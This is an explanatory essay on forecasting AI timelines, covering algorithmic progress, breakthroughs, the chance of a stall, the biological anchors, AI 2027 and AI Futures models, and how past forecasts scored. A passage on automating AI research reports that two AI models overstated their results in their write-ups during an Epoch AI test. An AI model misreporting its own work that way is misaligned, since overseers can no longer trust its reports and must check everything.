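In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the importance of data directly by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and better recipes to using 3.7 times as much. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same scrape of the web, and filtering a fixed stock of text can only improve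 it up to a limit. But the largest model used only 1e19 FLOP, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models. They also think compute savings understate what model research achieved, since much of it made large training runs possible.

### Giving breakthroughs their own arrival rate

A forecaster who distrusts the smooth trend can treat breakthroughs as separate events and estimate how often they occur. This is hardest for something that has never happened. In 2021, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a method for such cases that he called semi-informative priors, and applied it to human-level AI.

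Davidson treated every year since 1956 as a failed attempt to build human-level AI. He set the chance of success in the first year at about one in 300, by comparing human-level AI with other ambitious goals in science and technology. Each failure then lowers the estimate, much as in Laplace's rule. After 64 failures the chance for the next year was 1/364, and the chance of success within 16 years, by 2036, was 16/379, or about 4%. Counting attempts in units of research effort or compute instead of years gives a higher probability, because both were growing quickly and many more attempts would fit into the same 16 years. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

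By design, these figures don't account for how capable AI already is. The method is useful mainly because it requires the forecaster to define what counts as an attempt.

The record of breakthroughs in general is short. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count three major ones in 14 years: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. The formula that Sevilla and Erdil apply to past events then gives a chance of 1 − (14/19)⁴, or 71%, of at least one more within five years. But the record starts with AlexNet, so it was certain to include that breakthrough. Leaving AlexNet out reduces the chance to 60%, while adding reasoning models as another breakthrough would raise it again.

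A breakthrough must also solve the right problem in time. Suppose breakthroughs come every seven years on average and AI progress has just stalled. The chance of a breakthrough within two years is 25%. If only half of all breakthroughs would help with this obstacle, the chance of getting a useful one in that time is 13%.

### Counting an invention twice

A forecaster who extends the trend in algorithmic progress and then adds a bonus for the next breakthrough counts breakthroughs twice, because the trend already includes them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress, so they measure it as the growth in capability that compute doesn't account for. Economists estimate technological progress in the same way, as the growth left after counting labour and capital. In AI, the remainder includes the transformer, better data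 and every other past invention, along with any errors in measuring compute.

Suppose efficiency improved 1,000-fold in six years, of which a factor of 100 came from small steps and a factor of ten from one breakthrough. Extending the trend for another six years gives another 1,000-fold gain. Adding a further factor of ten for the next big idea gives 10,000, which is too much. To model breakthroughs separately, the forecaster first has to remove the old one from the trend, then let new ones arrive at random, once every six years on average:

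| Breakthroughs in six years | Chance | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100 |
| One | 37% | 1,000 |
| Two | 18% | 10,000 |
| Three or more | 8% | 100,000 or more |

The median is still 1,000, so the separate model doesn't make the forecast more optimistic, but it does show a 37% chance of getting only a tenth of what extrapolating the trend would give.

Gains can overlap even when researchers measure them carefully. The factors of 12 and 3.7 that Patel and Han found multiply to about 44, but when they combined the newest data with the newest recipe, they got only about a 15-fold improvement. In the transformer experiments, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but making all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9.

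Epoch's 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, so a forecaster who uses it should add the gain from reasoning models separately. Adding that gain to Epoch's tenfold figure would be a mistake, because that figure already covers all training. If much of the past efficiency gain came from using old inventions at larger scales, a forecaster who assumes slower compute growth also has to lower the efficiency trend.

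### Declining to forecast

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues separate extensions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. Many researchers are already working on extensions such as longer memory. A shift might involve analogue hardware, networks that imitate the electrical spikes of real neurons, or reinforcement learning in place of pre-training. Genewein and colleagues consider it "near impossible" to predict such shifts and their effects, and concentrate on the extensions.

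This caution makes sense for the content of an invention, because anyone who could fully describe a future training method would already have invented it. It makes less sense for how often inventions occur, since an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Leaving paradigm shifts out of a numerical forecast also isn't neutral, because in practice it gives them a probability of zero unless they are already part of an efficiency trend.

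Genewein and colleagues caution against dismissing the possibility of a paradigm shift, and recommend studying the theoretical limits of intelligence, which would hold under any paradigm. This could show how much improvement is possible, but not when someone will find a way to achieve it. Whether a technique counts as an extension of the current paradigm or a shift to a new one also depends on hindsight. Reasoning models are now part of the current paradigm by definition, but in 2022 a sceptic could have called them the missing new idea.

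### Do obstacles call forth solutions?

Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come when researchers hit the ceiling of the old paradigm. The events of late 2024 did not happen in that order, although they seem to support the idea. OpenAI had developed and released o1 before the disappointments became public, and at least part of the work was done earlier still. It helped that the company already had a second line of research well under way. Hu and Tong found that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were working on their own versions, so the remedy did not depend on one company.

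Reasoning also depended on the scaling that came before it. Epoch AI thinks training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. An invention that needs large models can't help developers who are unable to scale beyond smaller ones. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) also warned that the burst of progress could slow once reinforcement learning had caught up with the compute available, since reinforcement learning's rapid growth began from a very low level.

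The longer history includes obstacles that nobody overcame for decades. Most of the field gave up on neural networks, and for much of that time only a minority of researchers worked on them. We know in 2026 that a solution followed, but an investor who bet on neural networks in the 1970s would have seen only the obstacle. People who argue that solutions always turn up draw their examples from fields that are still advancing. They leave out fields where nobody paid for another solution, such as the race for faster aircraft.

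In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in several industries by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers working on it. Across the US economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so research effort has had to double in that time to keep growth steady.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that the number of researchers working on computer chips rose 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so each doubling took about 16% more researchers than the last. If AI efficiency behaved the same way, threefold annual gains would require research effort to grow by roughly 26% a year, and tenfold gains by roughly 62%. AI companies have been increasing their compute much faster than that. If research effort stopped growing, progress would continue,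 but its pace would halve after about five more doublings of efficiency.

### A larger field with narrower interests

This calculation counts researchers as if each explored something different, but Lu and colleagues argue that their work increasingly overlaps. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, and measured how unequally attention was spread over them. The Gini coefficient, which is zero if every keyword gets the same attention and close to one if a single keyword gets nearly all of it, had been flat for decades before rising from 0.26 in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, to 0.33 in 2025. Of almost 919,000 moves by researchers from one subfield to another, 54% ended in AI.

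Lu and colleagues also tracked ideas, using nouns as a stand-in. A noun counts as an established idea if at least ten papers use it in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. After each breakthrough, the number of living ideas rose along an S-curve to a higher plateau, then fell below it. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. Since large language models arrived, the curve has already started to bend down, though they say this period is too short for a firm conclusion.

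If they are right, a forecaster who counts each researcher-year as an attempt in Davidson's method will expect the next breakthrough too soon, because 10,000 people improving transformers make fewer than 10,000 independent attempts to replace them.

Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about this result: researchers can describe new methods in familiar words, and investment and compute were growing at the same time, so the transformer may not have caused the change. The data also miss most unpublished industrial research. This is a serious gap because OpenAI developed o1 privately, and nobody could have predicted it by counting nouns in public papers. The result is better evidence about where a replacement for the current paradigm might come from than about how fast companies will improve the current one.

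### Can AI supply the inventions?

AI could add researchers far faster than universities can. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether current models can invent a training method. It gave two models a problem that people had recently solved with a method the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores don't show how well they can invent one.

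A single problem is a small sample, and 15% of a good idea is still useful if a company can run thousands of attempts. But if an AI system overrates its own results, someone else has to check them, and checking becomes the slow step.

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 cover more routine research. Its agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. People chose these tasks and assigned them to the agents, so the figures show AI speeding up the work around an invention more than coming up with the idea. As another sign of help from AI, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter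 of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Such help could become self-reinforcing if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI, because each improvement would then yield enough extra AI research to produce a larger one. Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of that threshold. Many of them assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, and assuming a tenfold rate would raise them. But they also count gains that may have come from larger training runs as the result of research, and excluding those gains would lower them. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

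AI may find some kinds of improvement much more easily than others. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could improve training data simply by trying many selections and seeing which produce the best models. New architectures are harder to find that way. A researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 says many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. The transformer's advantage shows that an idea can also look modest until somebody scales it up. Automated researchers would need large experiments to find out which ideas work at large scale, so a shortage of compute would slow them too.

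## How do timeline forecasts include the chance of a stall?

The headline date in a forecast of an AI milestone is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. Allowing for a stall moves the median very little, and a forecaster with a later median can still be more optimistic about the next few years.

Suppose two forecasters both publish a median of five years. The first rules out a stall and sees an 80% chance that the milestone takes between 2.5 and 10 years. The second sees a 20% chance of a stall that delays the milestone for decades. To reach the same overall median, the second forecaster must be more optimistic about the no-stall case, with a median of 4.2 years. The table shows each forecaster's chance that the milestone has arrived, treating the no-stall forecasts as bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

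| Years from now | No stall possible | 20% chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 21% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 76% |
| 15 | 98% | 79% |

The second forecaster, who worries about a stall, is more bullish than the first about the next three years, but thinks there is a 21% chance that the milestone will still be to come after 15 years. The first forecaster puts that chance at 2%. Published forecasts differ in where they account for a possible stall, and some leave it out.

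### Biological anchors and the leftover 10%

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, explicitly set aside some probability for being wrong. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She then projected when developers could afford that much compute.

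Others had used the brain this way before. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's contribution was to weigh several comparisons against each other:

| Hypothesis about the compute needed | Weight |
|---|---|
| As much as a brain uses while growing up | 5% |
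| A brain-sized network, learning from short tasks | 20% |
| A brain-sized network, learning from medium-length tasks | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, learning from long tasks | 15% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| As much as evolution used to produce the brain | 10% |
| None of these | 10% |

The three brain-sized networks differ in how much data they must process before it is clear whether a change has made them better or worse. This is clear immediately for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for a model that runs a company. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea of task horizons in AI back to this part of Cotra's report.

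The last row has no date, so if we count it as "not in the foreseeable future", the forecast can never rise above 90%. For the whole forecast to reach 50% by 2050, Cotra's median, the six dated hypotheses together had to reach 56%. Without the last row, the same estimates would have given a somewhat earlier median.

The 10% covers only the possibility of a mistake about how much compute is needed. A collapse in investment would instead affect the projection of what developers can afford. Still, a reader who thinks 10% is too low can replace it with another number and see how the forecast changes, which is harder to do with most later forecasts.

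### Three growth curves with no ceiling

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The forecast estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

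The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, the time for n doublings is:

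T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The two forecasters also disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. The formula gives these times from March 2025, before any adjustment for cost or for AI speeding up research:

| Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
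|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 45% | 29 | 37 |
| The same time | 45% | 45 | 73 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10% | 71 | 168 |

Even on the slowest curve, AI reaches a ten-year horizon in 14 years. None of the three curves levels off, so this part of the model gives no weight to a permanent ceiling.

Critics focused on the fastest curve, whose doubling times shrink so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. If AI had begun with a horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes, it would reach ten years only about five months later. Lifland therefore put nearly half his weight on a curve for which AI's present ability hardly matters. The critics also saw no evidence that doubling times shrink by exactly 10%, which the original model treated as certain.

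Lifland and Jurkovic justified the fast curve by arguing that someone who can do a one-month task needs few new skills for a two-month one. The AI Futures Project, which Lifland belongs to, later added that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, at which point the horizon must be infinite. This is a fair argument that the curve bends upwards at some point, but it assumes that no limit stops AI first, and it doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025.

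In May 2025 Lifland revised the model in response to feedback. His median from this method moved from 2027 to 2029, and the upper end of his 80% range moved from 2039 to 2052. In December he and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. They considered this unavoidable because the evidence was too limited to extrapolate from conclusively. They also disclosed a programming error that had made the median about nine months too early.

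Their second method does allow for unknown obstacles. It predicts when AI will master a set of research engineering tasks, then adds time for each known gap between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests. It also adds time for gaps nobody has thought of. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for these, with an 80% range of 1 to 30 months, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months. But under these estimates, developers get past every unknown obstacle, usually within a couple of years. An obstacle that takes 20 years to solve is so far outside Lifland's range that it has practically no effect on the forecast.

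Both methods also assume no war, pandemic, government slowdown or serious disruption to supply chains. The forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the results for these risks. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explains that it moved its median by about a year, from 2032 to 2033, mainly because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or the leading companies might stumble or have other priorities. Lifland's final median was 2030, with an upper end beyond 2050.

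A further objection, in *Comments on AI 2027*, was that the forecast had compute and algorithms improving exponentially after 2028 at half their earlier rate, which the commenter found implausible. Halving the growth rate accounts for a predictable slowdown, but not for one that starts in 2026 or leaves almost no growth.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, replaced these methods with a single model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model runs many simulations with different parameter values. In each simulation, human researchers and AI coders use compute to improve algorithms, and better algorithms lead to more automation.

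With Lifland's central estimates, changes to the model itself moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Assuming that early AI coders speed up research less added about two of those five years. Slower growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments use, and various new estimates added about one year each. The AI Futures Project notes that these corrections changed its views more than the new evidence about AI did.

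Compute growth slows in every simulation. Thomas Kwa's METR research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), approximates the model's later compute growth as twofold a year in 2030, falling steadily to 1.25-fold by 2058. This slowdown reflects an expected shortage of chips and money, not the chance of something unexpected. It lengthens the tail of the forecast because the same progress takes more years once growth is slow.

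The shape of the time-horizon trend matters even more. METR reports in its note that changing a single parameter, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect in December 2025. When he assumed steady rather than accelerating doublings, his forecast moved five years later, to 2034, although a doubling time of four months brought it back to 2030.

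The model has no setting for an unknown barrier, so the forecasters adjust its results by hand. Lifland's adjustment in December 2025 moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and errors in the model. It also moved his 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. His 10th-percentile date was mid-2027.

These dates give some idea of how likely he thought a stall was. His 10% date was 1.5 years away and his median 6.5 years, about 4.3 times as far. If the forecast had been symmetric on a logarithmic scale, his 90% date would have been 4.3 times as far away as his median, in about 2054. He put it 31 years later. We would expect a long tail like this from someone who thinks AI will probably arrive soon but that progress might stall, though slower growth in compute accounts for some of it.

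Kokotajlo put the chance of no human-level AI by 2050 at 6%. A 5% yearly risk of a stall implies a 19% chance of one within four years, which was roughly the time to his median forecast for the Automated Coder. The two figures are compatible if about two-thirds of those stalls end before 2050. He expected short timelines even though he thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, as reinforcement learning caught up with the available compute.

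In a footnote, the group considers how long a trend can be trusted, using much the same reasoning as Gott's rule, and says that nobody should confidently extend METR's trend for 30 years. The simulations still run past 2050. Kokotajlo raised the possibility of including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the trend's slope, and stalls could naturally be included the same way.

### The 2026 updates

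AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, each at least a year and a half earlier than before. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one.

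The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reports slightly earlier dates again. It adds two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

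All three methods gave him similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement gives some protection against a mistake about any one measure, but much less against a stall, because horizons, revenue and programming speed would all stop improving if the models did. The methods are also less independent because the same person guessed the parameters for all three.

The update includes the clearest correction for unknown limits. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the model. He thought this was too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. This raised the chance of no Automated Coder by January 2035 from just over 10% to 20%. He also suggested that AI's judgement and reliability may improve more slowly than its technical skill, which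 would make programmers' gains level off. The model doesn't track this possible limit separately.

Halstead's 20% covers only technical obstacles. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it did not make clear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for government intervention, and that some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. Its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen also has to include other causes of delay. If there is a 25% chance that regulation, war or a financial crisis delays the Automated Coder past January 2030, Halstead's 60% chance that it arrives by then falls to 45%.

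Lifland and Kokotajlo have worked with the same model and the same evidence for a year, and their median forecasts are still about as far apart as before. When a reader pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning. This suggests that much of each forecast still comes from judgement that the model doesn't capture.

### A model that cannot stall

Kwa built a smaller model than the AI Futures Project's, with 8 parameters instead of 33, in which it is easier to see why a stall never appears:

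dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)))

- S is the efficiency of algorithms, and C is compute, so C × S is effective compute.
- L is the number of human researchers.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, the human researchers concentrate on fewer tasks.
- α and ζ set how much additional labour and compute help.
- β sets how much harder algorithms become to improve.
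- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks.
- v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

L and C are positive, so S always grows. Effective compute therefore rises without limit, and f approaches 100%. Different parameters change how long this takes but can't prevent it. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

A simplified calculation shows how much the forecast depends on continued growth. Suppose AI could do half the tasks in January 2026, the top of Kwa's range, and that v is near the middle of his range, so that going from half to 73% takes a 17-fold rise in effective compute. Going from half to 99% then takes a rise of about 500,000-fold. If algorithms improve fivefold and compute grows 2.6-fold each year, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and AI reaches 99% in about five years. If that growth fell to twofold a year at the start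 of 2028, AI would not reach 99% until the middle of 2039.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. Unusually, he defines the wall. Growth in compute and staff would slow around 2030, nobody would find a better architecture, and companies would run out of new ways to turn spending into better models. He notes that developers have already found several such ways, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and that one or two more could be enough to keep progress going. But he doesn't estimate how likely the wall is, so readers have to judge that themselves before relying on the 2036 date.

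### One date from many minds

Forecasts from expert surveys include the chance of a stall but don't separate it from other factors. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When they asked instead when all human occupations could be fully automated, the answer was 2116, as Sarma and colleagues report. The two definitions are close, so a difference of 69 years suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether respondents gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

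Someone who answers 2047 may expect slow, steady progress to reach the milestone around then. Another respondent may give the same 50% chance by 2047 because they think there is a 45% chance that current methods never get there, and a 91% chance that they succeed by 2047 if they work at all. Only the first should be surprised if AI reaches the milestone in 2030. The survey asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so wars should not affect their answers. It had no separate question about technical limits.

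Forecasting markets cover even more possible causes of a stall. At the end of 2025, a combination of questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting sites, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. Market questions resolve on what actually happens, so this forecast includes the chance of delay from a ban or a war as well as from a technical barrier. It is therefore not directly comparable to a 2030 forecast from a model built on the assumption that nobody interferes.

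Survey organisers could learn more by asking experts separately how likely a lasting stall is before the milestone, and when they expect the milestone if there is no such stall. The answers would show whether experts disagree about the speed of progress or about whether it will continue.

### Seventy to thirty

Dwarkesh Patel's December 2023 essay *Will scaling work?* presents a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic about whether scaling will keep improving AI. The Skeptic calculates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 1e35 FLOP and about 100,000 times as much data as developers seem to have. The Skeptic argues that small improvements in data efficiency can't close that gap, so further scaling depends on models learning from data they generate themselves. The Believer answers that performance has improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute,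 and asks why a persistent limit should lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning.

Patel then tentatively gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to human-level AI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right and nothing resembling a language model would get there. These odds include an explicit chance of a fundamental limit, unlike a survey median or Amodei's 90%.

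Patel's two options don't cover every case, because scaling could also succeed in 2045. But he can revise the 30% because it is tied to specific arguments. The Skeptic complained that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities, and OpenAI released o1 nine months later. If a success like that was 90% likely in a world where scaling eventually works and 40% likely in one where it doesn't, Patel's 70% should have risen to 84%. The Skeptic's other doubts, such as whether models can learn from a single new insight as a child does, would account for much of the remaining 16%.

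### Scenarios instead of odds

Other planners describe several paths without choosing between them, typically one where AI progress stalls, one where it continues steadily and one where it accelerates. Unlike a median date, these paths let planners work out the consequences of a stall in detail, such as which data centres would lose money and which research would no longer be needed.

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a specific story is less likely to be true than a vague one but more useful for working out what might happen, even if that exact course of events is unlikely. AI 2027's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but the scenario did not cover the alternatives. A reader who knows only the story would not learn that its authors gave stalls and delays considerable weight.

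Scenarios can also cover cases that most forecasts would give very low probability. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, far beyond mainstream estimates such as a gain of about 1.5 percentage points in annual productivity growth. A government can then consider how it would handle taxes or unemployment in that case.

Scenarios without probabilities are hard to use for dividing a budget, because readers may give each one the same weight without noticing. A stall then gets 33% if there are three scenarios, but only 25% if someone splits the accelerating one into fast and very fast, even though nothing about AI has changed.

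In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the dates would change under a different level of investment or a diplomatic agreement. Officials could then use the probabilities to see how their own choices might affect the timeline. The researchers also want independent institutions to test influential forecasting models, as others do with climate and economic models.

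Language models drafted most of the RAND report, while people directed, checked and revised the work. Readers can check the sources as usual, but they have reason not to count the report's overview of the field as a fully independent opinion, because such models learn from much of the same literature that the report reviews.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for changing a plan. The first is AI completing software projects of several weeks. The second is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, at which point planners should stop assuming that advanced AI is far away. Kwa roughly estimates that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, so this second warning may come early. Both triggers are signs of fast progress. To prepare for a stall, planners would need a trigger based on slow progress, such as a year in which much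 larger training budgets produce no clear improvement on work that people have judged by hand.

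## Have explicit probabilities done better than open-ended expectations?

Over the past two years, AI has improved faster than most published forecasts predicted but more slowly than several company leaders promised. Many of the best-known claims about scaling can't be included in this comparison because the people who made them never specified what would prove them wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

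For yes-or-no questions, forecasters usually use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

- p is the probability that the forecaster gave the event.
- o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

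Suppose two forecasters state each January how likely AI is to get through the year without a stall:

| Stated chance of no stall | Score if there is no stall | Score if there is a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

A year without a stall favours the first forecaster, who gave it a 95% chance, over the second, who gave it 70%, but only by 1.36 to 1. Someone who started out trusting both equally would need about eight such years before favouring the first by ten to one. A single stall would favour the second by six to one, offsetting almost six years without one.

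To score Altman's "There is no wall", someone would have to turn it into a forecast, such as a 90% chance that the longest time horizon METR has measured will at least double within a year. Critics who say AI is hitting a wall would have to do the same with their claim.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The widest recent comparison is the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd checked 18 months of forecasts by AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. He included his own forecasts, some of which he made as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

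| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
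| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd found that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but two of his five formal forecasts missed his stated range, and both predicted much slower progress than occurred.

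He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He was able to correct both mistakes by the end of 2025 because he had written down numbers that turned out to be wrong, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

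The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, which earns a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution counts. Aidan McLau had publicly given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one in 2025. The solution came nine months after his deadline, but his forecast earned a better score of 0.36.

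By contrast, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now. Naam found that forecasts based on METR's time horizons have overestimated what AI can do at work.

The AI 2027 scenario underestimated some developments and overestimated others. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from the scenario's own publisher, the AI Futures Project, found that AI was speeding up research less than projected. OpenAI's valuation also reached $500 billion later than projected, by October 2025 instead of June. Todd estimates overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes this unusually aggressive scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

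### Right about the tests, wrong about the money

Todd's sample could make forecasters look worse than they are, because he discusses many forecasts that AI quickly surpassed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a useful check because it covers every question in one survey. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

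| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

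This group forecast the test scores well. Their FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24% by the time the organisers updated their reference figures. Still, the group was much closer than Todd, who expected only 32% a year later. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible, probably because they hadn't checked the maximum.

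Survey respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024 as its starting point instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. The respondents were among the most bullish forecasters anywhere, so their mistake is hard to attribute to a general bias against AI.

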